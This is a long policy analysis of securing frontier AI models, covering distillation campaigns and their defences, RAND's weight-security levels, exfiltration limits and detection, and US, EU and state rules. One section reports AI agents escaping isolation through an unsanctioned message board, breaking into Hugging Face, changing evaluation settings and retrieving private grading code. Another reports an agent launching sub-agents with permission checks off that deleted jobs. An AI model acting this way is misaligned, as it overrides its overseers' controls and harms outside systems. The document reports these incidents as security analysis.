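The US agencies date the campaigns to late 2024 or earlier, over a year before Anthropic's first report. Just Security reports that in 2024, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly connected to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API.

Anthropic didn't say how long the three campaigns in its February report lasted. The Alibaba campaign ran for 45 days, and at its average rate, the operators needed about 11 minutes to collect as many responses as the chemistry experiment used. The earliest activity in the July campaign was on July 1, and OpenAI ended the campaign within four weeks. OpenAI may have noticed the activity that day and been slow to act, or it may have traced the activity back to that date later and acted faster once it knew.

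A host that closes an account can't recover the responses already taken, so it can only partly revoke access to a closed model's outputs. But unlike someone who has downloaded the weights, a distiller has to return for each new model, as MiniMax did, which gives the host another chance to block it.

A model's developer may not see the requests. CNAS notes that when a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the requests go to Amazon, which promises not to share them with the developer. If a campaign is spread across several clouds, each company sees only part of it. Resellers can also disguise the customer's identity and location, although the prompts still reach the company hosting the model. Uren writes that identity checks are less effective because some resellers recruit people in low-income countries to complete them in person. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described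 the leading US companies' efforts to detect and prevent misuse as having "mixed success".

Defences have improved since the summer. OpenAI tested its own with six AI attackers that adapted their tactics to the target. According to 日本時事新聞, their average success rate in extracting reasoning from an earlier question fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra at launch to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current question, it fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. The models also changed, so the new protections may not account for the whole drop. If these rates held in practice, 16,000 attempts to extract earlier reasoning would succeed about 32 times instead of 8,640.

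OpenAI also bans whole networks of connected accounts. 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese technology report, says that the company bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week in total, and that the number rose markedly over the summer. A high number of bans shows effort, but could also mean that distillers replace their accounts easily.

Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new methods have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. The figure covers only hidden reasoning taken through Anthropic's own platform, according to 日本時事新聞, so it doesn't show what happens on other companies' clouds. 许 reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack, and that its classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of requests. OpenAI did not give a comparable error rate. Both companies' defenses also affect honest developers.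 OpenAI's newest models discard earlier reasoning if a developer's software edits the conversation, which can make responses slower, more expensive and sometimes worse, and Anthropic charges for requests that its classifiers block.

These measures work best against large campaigns that target hidden reasoning. At the Alibaba campaign's average rate, 200 accounts could collect in one day as many ordinary responses as the chemistry experiment used. A developer that buys a reseller's logs doesn't have to send any requests.

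## Weight theft: security assessments and known incidents

Distillation produces a weaker model, but someone who steals the weights gets the original. The thief can strip its safeguards, as anyone can with an open model, and needs no further access to the developer's systems. Other outsiders still can't get the weights unless the thief publishes them or loses control of them.

Blocking distillation may make theft more attractive. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of the company's assessment, says Anthropic expects theft to become harder to prevent, partly because the incentive to steal weights rises as the company checks customers more strictly and makes its outputs less useful for training copycat models.

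A thief may also find models that aren't available to customers. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on AI companies' security, points out that developers keep internal versions without model-level safeguards and others trained to behave dangerously for research. Someone who stole one of these wouldn't need to tamper with it. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, another commentary on the August assessment, Anthropic has a model somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 that it uses only internally.

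### RAND's five levels

Most discussion of weight theft uses the terms of *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024). Its researchers interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 ways of obtaining a model's weights. Many are common in other security breaches, such as exploiting outdated software, stealing passwords or bribing staff. Others include eavesdropping on the signals that hardware gives off, armed break-ins and military takeover. RAND found that attackers had already used the great majority of the 38 against real targets. The list also includes distillation, because RAND counts mimicking a model as a way of taking it.

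RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defined a security level (SL) to match each one:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Access controls, basic encryption |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside testing of defences |
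| SL3 | Cybercrime groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without reading them |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Output limits built into hardware, isolated storage |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no connection to outside networks |

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because it assumes that stronger attackers will know of unreported flaws.

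A developer can't make up for a gap in one area by spending more in another. Excellent password security doesn't help if a second copy of the weights sits on a poorly guarded server. Eight of the 38 attack methods are probably too difficult for criminals and ordinary insiders but feasible for states, so a company that has only fought off criminals may have no defence against these eight.

The levels are based on expert judgement, and the experts agreed less about the higher ones. They largely accepted the measures for SL1 and SL2. But some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. They also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights, and some insisted on no more than the low tens. A claim to have reached SL4 is therefore much less informative than a claim to have reached SL2.

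RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a standard for AI data centres at that level. It gives developers a more detailed target, but it isn't evidence that anyone has built such a data centre.

### Where leading developers stand

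METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, compared developers' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that each commits the developer to protect more dangerous models against more sophisticated thieves. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, recommends security from about SL2 to about SL4, depending on what a model can do. These policies describe what developers intend to do, so a recommendation of SL4 for a future model doesn't show how securely today's weights are stored.

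Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes the company's current defences in unusual detail. Anthropic says it protects the weights of its more capable models against most attackers outside governments, including criminal groups and corporate spies. It lists ten controls, including requirements that a second employee approve access to the weights, that staff devices run only approved software, and that privileged users of its cloud systems log in again every hour.

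The same report excludes three kinds of attacker:

- state programmes that specifically target Anthropic
- about ten other groups with state-level resources and the skill to develop new attacks
- sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights

Anthropic says that stopping sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers would take more investment than it has made so far. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* adds that no other frontier developer could stop them either. Anthropic's admission about itself is credible because a company has little reason to invent such a weakness. Its claims about what its controls achieve are harder to check, since the public version of the report withholds caveats about six of the ten.

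Two outside estimates, neither of them an audit, put the leading companies' security near SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes it as broadly equivalent to SL3, with a few measures from SL4. Lisa Thiergart, who led the work on the SL5 standard, said in *Security*, an undated talk, that most frontier companies were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that some were much further behind. Thiergart called this a personal estimate and noted that the companies don't publish the information.

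Anthropic's account also suggests that its security falls short of full SL3, because RAND's definition of that level includes insiders. The best available evidence suggests that leading developers can probably stop most criminals, may fail against a well-placed employee, and would probably fail against a determined state.

Cloud computing makes the security of closed weights less certain, because a developer's security then depends partly on companies that compete with it. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an essay about an earlier version of the company's policy, argues that Anthropic's promise to withstand corporate espionage teams has to include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which also sell Anthropic's models through their own clouds. The essay doesn't show that any of the three has tried to take the weights.

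Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated on October 19, 2026, sets a goal of completing a strong majority of a list of security improvements by July 1, 2027. The company has built prototypes of its main working environments under extreme security, mainly to learn how much such security would slow its staff down, but it gave less attention to physical protection. In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but by October it was planning to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments soon.

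OpenAI has published less. *Closing the AI Security Gap* quotes OpenAI's promise of extra security during development for models in its highest risk category, but finds the details vague or missing.

### A speed limit on copying

Weights are large, so a developer can slow a thief by capping how fast data may leave the machines that hold them. This is one of Anthropic's ten controls. Copying a terabyte takes about 11.6 days with a cap of 1 megabyte a second, but under three hours with a cap of 100 megabytes a second.

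The thief may not need the whole terabyte. RAND notes that models still work reasonably well when each weight is stored less precisely, and part of a model might be dangerous on its own. It advises developers to assume the useful file is at least ten times smaller than the original.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested how far a thief could shrink a model's weight file and still repair the model afterwards. The researchers compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights about 16-fold, then retrained it on a billion tokens. It lost only 1.6% of its accuracy on MMLU. Based on the numerical error in the compressed weights, they suggest that a 70-billion-weight model might shrink 160-fold, but they didn't demonstrate this with a working model.

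| Cap on outgoing data | Full terabyte | One tenth of the size | One sixteenth of the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabytes a second | 2.8 hours | 17 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days | 28 hours | 17 hours |
| 400 kilobytes an hour | 285 years | 29 years | 18 years |

The bottom row uses RAND's example of a limit for researchers who run their own code on the weights.

Slowing down a thief who is copying model weights helps only if defenders notice the theft before it finishes. Brown and colleagues assume that defenders have a fixed chance p of detecting the theft each day, so the chance that a thief finishes unnoticed is (1 − p)^T, where T is the number of days. If p is 5% and the thief copies 1 megabyte a second, the chance of finishing unnoticed is 55% for the full terabyte and 96% for a copy compressed to a sixteenth of that size. Raising p to 50% almost always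 stops the full copy, but the compressed copy still succeeds about 61% of the time. A cap of 1 megabyte a second is therefore too loose to rely on unless defenders can respond within hours.

Tightening the cap can interfere with legitimate use. At four bytes per token, a cap of 1 megabyte per second allows about 250,000 tokens per second, which might be enough for a modest text service but not for a popular one or one that sends video. RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits, with some calling them extremely useful and others calling them both ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. Attackers could also get around individual quotas by combining output from many accounts. In RAND's example, 50 accounts with a gigabyte of output a month each could together copy a terabyte in 20 months, or 100 gigabytes in two months.

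Capping output isn't enough when the thief hides data inside the model's ordinary responses, since those have to be sent out. Providers can look for hidden data by checking whether the model would really have produced each response. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining such checks with output limits, identity checks and a rule that every outgoing message must match an incoming request. Anthropic says its prototype already runs on the systems that serve customers.

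*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tested one such method on four models and reported that it quickly caught simpler attacks. It failed to detect some careful attacks within 250 responses, but those leaked only a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a terabyte would take about 270 trillion tokens, more than 600 times Nathan Lambert's high estimate for all the text in the three distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported in February. That rate is far too slow to steal weights in bulk, although a password or a short piece of code could still leak.

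Limits on network traffic don't stop an insider from carrying the weights out on a storage device, a thief from taking a second copy that the developer keeps somewhere less secure, or an intruder from using the model where it is. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how contractors at outside data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Claude Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took any weights, so cutting off the key ended the intruders' access.

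### Ideas are harder to guard than files

A rival can also take the methods behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. It identifies 44 ways these insights can get out and defines five security levels to match RAND's five classes of attacker.

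Weights can be kept on a few guarded servers, but insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. An employee can reveal one in a conversation or a conference talk, and a cap on outgoing data would not prevent that. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts, who rated human sources and careless procedures as highly feasible routes for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

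The main defence is to divide knowledge so that few people understand the whole. At the two highest levels, a company might have to put some teams in shielded rooms and restrict its researchers' travel. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more here than it does for weights, because so much of the daily work is sharing ideas.

Stolen insights reduce the cost of training a model, but the thief still has to train it. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. A developer two years behind that trend could therefore reach the same performance with about an eighth of the computing if it acquired all the missing insights. It would still need the chips, the data and the time, and the company it stole from would keep improving in the meantime.

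Weights are much more valuable than insights into how the model was built to an attacker who wants a capable model this month, but the insights may be more valuable in the long run to a rival state with plenty of computing power, since they also apply to later models. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods used to build the model.

### What has leaked so far

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Meta was sharing its model LLaMA with approved researchers when the weights appeared online in March 2023. In January 2024, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral confirmed that a model that performed almost as well as GPT-4 had leaked. Mistral said an employee of a customer with early access had passed it on.

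Both developers had shared the weights with selected users, so the leaks are better evidence about that practice than about break-ins. They support Solaiman's view that a gated download is an unreliable safeguard. They also happened when developers had much less reason to fear theft than they do now.

An outsider can also recover part of a model. As Brown and colleagues recount, Carlini and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the exact final layer of a model using only its public interface. The attack didn't give anyone a usable copy, because a large language model has dozens of layers and can't run on the final one alone. But it showed that a public interface can reveal actual weights, and RAND's experts were unsure how far such methods might go.

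None of the security assessments described here reports a confirmed case of an outsider stealing the full weights of a closed frontier model. In a policy statement on open-weight models, Anthropic quotes a broader accusation by US Vice President JD Vance, who said in Paris in 2025 that authoritarian regimes had "stolen and used AI" for military and surveillance purposes. In the quoted sentence, Vance doesn't identify a model or specify whether the regimes took weights, methods or something else.

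The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no theft has happened. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most advanced intruders stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them. A state that stole a model to use in secret would leave few outward signs. If it took the weights without disturbing anything, the only evidence might be in logs the developer hasn't read.

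A hidden mark in the weights could help investigators after a theft. Brown and colleagues found that these forensic watermarks need few resources and are reasonably robust, and preferred them to the other defences they tested. But fine-tuning can hide the mark, and investigators need a suspicious copy to examine, which they won't have if the thief keeps it on a private network.

Smaller lapses are easier to document. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. In March 2026, Anthropic exposed details of Mythos Preview through a badly configured website system, and later that month it accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. None of these incidents was weight theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worry about leaks like the messaging hack because staff discuss methods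 in messages.

### When the intruder is the company's own AI

RAND's classes of attacker are all human, but in July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI got past controls meant to contain them. METR investigated and published its findings in August. During a test of hacking ability, about 1,200 agents supposed to be isolated from one another communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face and broke in. METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

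In a separate incident on July 19, five agents ran commands on OpenAI's research computers. According to OpenAI, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*, they built on other agents' work, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

In these incidents, isolation failed on a large scale and agents found a way into OpenAI's research systems. The incidents were not weight theft, and they don't show that the agents could have reached the company's weights. Both failures still matter for weight security, because SL4 and SL5 depend heavily on isolation. Companies also increasingly give agents the kind of access that makes a human employee an insider risk. When a company runs hundreds of agents at once, a mistake in permissions has many more chances to cause harm.

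*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Automated monitoring didn't cover any of these agents, and Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this. If an agent had copied a sensitive file instead, no one might have noticed.

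Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the permission checks from being skipped. It also aims to set up central records of all its critical development work by January 1, 2027, and to have AI systems search them for threats from people and agents.

### One thief or everyone

Bengio and colleagues compare theft with an open release. The comparison is about right for the thief's own use of the model, but the effect on everyone else depends on who the thief is. A criminal group might sell copies, while a state has good reasons to keep the model to itself.

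| | One state steals the weights | The developer publishes them |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the model | That state and anyone it supplies | Anyone who can download and run it |
| Likely misuse | Espionage, surveillance, military use | The same, plus fraud, hacking and weapons attempts by smaller groups |
| Who can use it for defence | The thief, and customers of the developer | Anyone who can run it |
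| Further spread | Possible, through a leak, a sale or another theft | Immediate |

In its statement on open-weight models, Anthropic distinguishes two dangers. Its main concern is authoritarian governments having powerful AI, a danger it says is the same whether or not they publish the weights. Its secondary concern is that others will misuse the models in cyberattacks or biological attacks. Anthropic is writing about models trained by companies under those governments, but a stolen model raises the first danger in the same way.

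In the earlier example of 1,000 attackers, f (the share with a compliant version) barely changes if a state steals the model and keeps it secret, because the attackers still face a closed model. But the state could do more damage than all 1,000 together, so f is a poor measure of the harm from the theft.

The chance that a stolen model spreads further depends on how many groups hold it and for how long. If each holder had a 1% chance a month of losing control of its copy, an invented figure, the chance of a leak within six months would be about 6% with one holder and 17% with three. A state might also publish a stolen model on purpose, for instance to damage the company that made it. A leak after open models have caught up would add much less to what the public could already download.

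Secrecy can also hurt defenders. When a developer publishes a model, software companies and governments know that attackers have it and can hurry to fix their systems. After an undetected theft, they may believe they have months to do this while one of the most capable attackers is already using the model against them.

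## Where policy documents draw the line

A rule about AI models can depend on whether the weights are public, what users can do to the model, or how capable it is. US federal policy has mostly depended on whether the weights are public, and has treated closed models more strictly. The European Union and the US states that regulate frontier models start from the amount of computing used in training, a rough measure of capability. Few rules depend on what users can do to a model, so most don't address tampering through hosted fine-tuning.

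### Monitoring open weights instead of restricting them

In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy, published a report on powerful models with widely available weights. According to Toh and Jain's *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but that the government should build its ability to monitor them and respond as models improved. NTIA judged open models by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add beyond that of closed models and older technology.

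Officials can't watch how people use downloaded weights. They can only test new models, follow reported incidents and look for altered copies on public sites. NTIA's advice therefore works best if officials are ready to act before a release.

Six months later, the outgoing Biden administration took a stricter approach to closed models. On January 13, 2025, it published an export rule that, as Gomes describes, created a control category, 4E091, for the weights of certain closed models and excluded models whose weights are public. The category covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, unless they were less capable than the best open models. A company would have needed a licence to send a top closed model's weights to customers in many countries, but not to publish those weights for anyone to download.

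What Gomes calls a paradox has a practical explanation. A licence can help keep a secret file from spreading, but it does nothing about one that anyone can download. Few developers would give away a valuable model just to avoid the paperwork. The rule's main weakness was that it gave the government no say over publication, which spreads a dangerous ability further than any single export.

The rule never took full effect. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* reports that the White House announced in 2025 that it would undo the Biden administration's export controls on advanced AI chips, which were part of the same rule. That May, the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the rule. The AI Action Plan followed in July and promised to promote open-source models, according to TechTarget. The plan let developers choose between an open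 and a closed release, and offered help protecting AI technology from hackers and insiders.

### A review that covers only closed models

Models that could quickly find software flaws made the Trump administration more willing to intervene. In May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described the White House as preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, 15 months after Trump set out to free AI from government constraints. On June 2, Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026).

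The order singles out models by one kind of capability, hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified testing process to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and can help officials choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly doesn't authorise compulsory licensing for the release of new models. It doesn't distinguish between open and closed weights.

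The framework that officials built on the order defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, according to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported the exemption for open models in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. The order set a capability threshold, but under the framework only closed models can meet it.

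Outsiders can't check the details because the administration hasn't published the framework. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the thresholds and the list of trusted partners were unknown to the public and much of the industry. In October, Conner (2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an unanswered question in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

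The exemption is partly practical, because the framework relies on companies that want to stay on good terms with the US government. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the advisory firm Monument Advocacy said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3.

But American developers also publish weights. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, gives the example of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which reached the internet through a testing firm's mistake during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that it makes no sense to excuse the new version from the same testing just because Meta intends to give it away.

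MacCarthy also answers the objection that testing an open model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards. He writes that closed models can lose their safeguards too, through fine-tuning or distillation. The point about fine-tuning fits the experiments on GPT-4 and other hosted models. Distillation fits his claim less well, because it produces a different model without the safeguards and leaves the original model's safeguards in place. A better answer is to test the open model after removing its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

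A review before release is more valuable for an open model than for a closed one because it is the last chance to stop the release, whereas the host of a closed model can still repair a mistake later. The best argument for the exemption is that open models are several months behind closed ones at hacking, so officials who test the leading closed models already know roughly what open models will soon be able to do. That warns them but doesn't let them delay a particular release.

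Officials told industry representatives on August 4 that they were considering extending the reviews to open-weight models, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*. But the framework explicitly doesn't restrict open models once they are released, according to Axios. The administration hasn't made them a priority for support either. They were missing from a White House list of 15 critical technologies in August, as Stan (2026) noted in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*. In early December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open models, Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*.

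MacCarthy wants the government to be able to ban open models that fail their tests. A ban couldn't recall private copies, but MacCarthy points out that most people download weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and US law can reach both. Enforcement is more realistic for the largest open models, which few people can run at home, than for small ones. A ban wouldn't reach servers abroad, so MacCarthy also wants an agreement with China.

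### When access counts as an export

The government's strongest action against particular models in 2026 also applied to closed ones. On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the restriction covered its own foreign employees. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time.

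The 2025 rule would have controlled the transfer of weights, whereas this directive controlled the use of models whose weights stayed with Anthropic. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the directive as the first known US use of export-control powers in this way. Khawam asks what its legal basis is, since it isn't obvious that reading a model's responses counts as receiving an export of the model.

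Anthropic objected largely on the grounds of marginal risk. It understood that a jailbreak had prompted the directive, but it had received only verbal evidence of one. The reported jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt essentially all new releases. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, provided the process was transparent and set out in law.

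The government backed down in stages. Fortune (2026) reported on June 27 that Anthropic was restoring Mythos 5 to a set of approved infrastructure providers. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a June 30 letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick telling Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required". According to Fortune, Lutnick said publicly that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, but he did not explain what standard the model had met.

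The directive took effect immediately because Anthropic controlled access to the models. If their weights had been public, there would have been no service to switch off. This is good evidence that closed weights preserve the power to revoke access, but it also gives companies a reason to publish their weights. A closed developer can lose its whole market over a disputed jailbreak, while such an order is much less of a threat to an open developer whose model has the same flaw.

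### A memorandum and a bill on distillation

Export controls on weights don't prevent distillation, because distillation doesn't require access to the weights. On April 23, 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent a memorandum on distillation, NSTM-4, to the heads of executive departments and agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. CNAS quotes the memorandum's central finding that foreign entities based mainly in China were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. ASIS International reports that Michael Kratsios, the office's director, also wrote that distillation lets foreign companies "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models. Tests of the accused companies' models only partly support that claim.

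According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the memorandum commits the administration to telling US companies who is trying to distil their models and how, helping the companies coordinate, developing best practices with them, and exploring "a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. None of these commitments requires developers to act or penalises distillers.

NSTM-4 draws the line at a type of conduct, large-scale unauthorised copying. This fits the commercial complaint better than the safety problem. The chemistry experiment needed only about 5,000 harmless responses, far too few to count as industrial-scale collection. A small group could therefore gain a dangerous ability without running the kind of campaign the memorandum describes.

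The House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a related bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), the day before the memorandum. The bill would work in three steps:

1. Within 180 days, the executive branch would identify which entities of concern had run extraction attacks on US models, and who had supplied the fraudulent accounts. A report to Congress would follow 30 days later, with updates each year for three years.
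2. The government would publish a list of the attackers.
3. A committee led by the Commerce Department would vote on whether to put them on the Entity List, which restricts exports to them. The president could also freeze their property.

Just Security supports keeping the property sanctions optional, because the president could then offer not to impose them if the companies stopped distilling. It also supports the report to Congress, since the public record doesn't yet show how much any Chinese developer depends on distillation. An official finding would be more useful than the current accusations if it included enough evidence for outsiders to assess it.

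The bill would be difficult to put into practice because cloud companies would have to screen their customers for links to listed firms, and American businesses have already built products on those firms' open models. Sanctions could complicate licensing and hosting for these models, but couldn't withdraw the published weights. Other Chinese developers can also learn from a distilled model once its weights are public, even if they are never listed themselves.

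Better cooperation between US developers might help sooner. Just Security reports that they share little information with each other about distillation, partly because they aren't sure what antitrust law allows. It recommends that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance like their 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information. More sharing would make it easier to detect distillation campaigns spread across several companies.

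After the committee's vote, the bill still had to pass both chambers of Congress and receive the president's signature. Just Security wrote that lawmakers might attach it to the annual defence bill.

### When the customer fears the off switch

In June 2026, Trump also signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in the military and the intelligence agencies. It gives several departments 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to secure America's most advanced AI, "including from malicious distillation attacks". The partnerships can include shared intelligence, joint attack exercises, staff vetting and better protection for data centres.

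This offer addresses the main weakness in developers' security, defence against determined states. But the memorandum sets no minimum standard for companies that decline, and it doesn't tie the help to any particular level of security.

NSPM-11 treats a host's control over the government's own AI systems as a danger. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system they depend on unless the federal government knows and approves. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, subject to waivers of up to a year.

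A provider can cut off an army's access to a model just as it can cut off an attacker's. An agency can reduce its dependence on the provider through a contract or by running a model on its own machines, and NSPM-11 tells agencies to adapt both commercial and open-source technology. If more customers insist on holding the weights themselves, more copies of closed models will exist outside the developer's control, and each will need protection from theft.

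### Europe: open weights up to a point

The EU's AI Act sets duties according to both a model's openness and its risk. A general-purpose model released under a free and open-source licence, with public weights, is exempt from some documentation duties. Its developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption ends if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations, as Toh and Jain note. The developer then has the same duties as the developer of a closed model with systemic risk, including testing, risk reduction and cybersecurity.

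Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model with open weights does not qualify for the exemption if its licence bans commercial use or caps the number of users. This excludes many models that people casually call open source.

The cybersecurity duty covers both the model and the machines that hold it. The Code of Practice, which developers can follow voluntarily to show that they comply, calls for protecting the weights from criminals, insiders and other expected thieves. A developer can skip these measures if its model is less capable than one whose weights are already public. The January 2025 export rule had a similar exception, and Google DeepMind's safety framework has one too. Under these exceptions, each more capable open release lowers the security required for some closed models.

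The Commission's guidelines also set a threshold for when someone who fine-tunes a model takes on a provider's duties, usually a third of the computing used to train the original model. For gpt-oss-120b, which took 2.1 million GPU-hours to train, that would be about 700,000 GPU-hours, or $2.8 million at $4 an hour. Fine-tuning that strips safeguards or restores filtered knowledge cost less than $100 in several published experiments. The threshold can therefore cover a company that rebuilds a model, but it will exclude nearly everyone who tampers with one, whether on a private machine or through a hosted service.

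A rule could instead depend on whether a modification removed safeguards or added a dangerous ability. That would match the risk better, but regulators would have to test the altered model, and they can't test a private copy they don't know about. The rule would be easiest to enforce for hosted fine-tuning, where the provider has the altered model and could run the test.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models that reviews European and other regulation, argues that current governance frameworks aren't equipped for models that nobody can recall and whose safeguards users can bypass. The EU's approach supports this claim about bypassed safeguards, but it handles the recall problem somewhat better because its strictest duties apply to the most capable open models both before and after they reach the market.

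### What two states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whether open or closed. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. This requirement addresses theft of unreleased weights but does not stop developers from publishing them.

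SB 53 counts computing power used for later fine-tuning towards its threshold, but its main duties fall only on very large companies, so they don't apply to someone who removes the safeguards from a downloaded model. Unauthorised access to model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a government could steal a model and keep it secret without triggering a report under that provision. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) makes a similar criticism of state laws in general, saying they don't cover what happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

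The California law also sets a baseline for marginal risk. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't dismiss dangerous advice just because an older open model also gives it. This avoids a moving baseline, which would let small increases in risk add up.

The RAISE Act, which the New York legislature passed in June 2025, was more specific. It counted some models distilled from a frontier model as frontier models themselves if the computing cost more than $5 million, and it listed theft or accidental release of weights among safety incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The original text shows that a legislature can include distillation and theft in its definitions without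 banning open weights, but the $5 million threshold would have missed the cheap distillation in the chemistry experiment.

### Releases between open and closed

Developers have tried releases that fall between open and closed. Z.AI, for example, first limited GLM-5.3 to approved users. Tse and colleagues explain that starting closed has an advantage because a developer can release the weights later but can't recall them once they are out. A restricted first stage gives outside testers time to find problems while the developer can still withhold the weights.

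In a staged release, the developer's control depends on what the first users receive. The developer can stop the release at any point if they have only hosted access, but if they receive the weights, one of them can leak them, as happened with Meta's LLaMA. Staging also postpones the final decision without changing its consequences, because the first stage's protections end when the weights become public.

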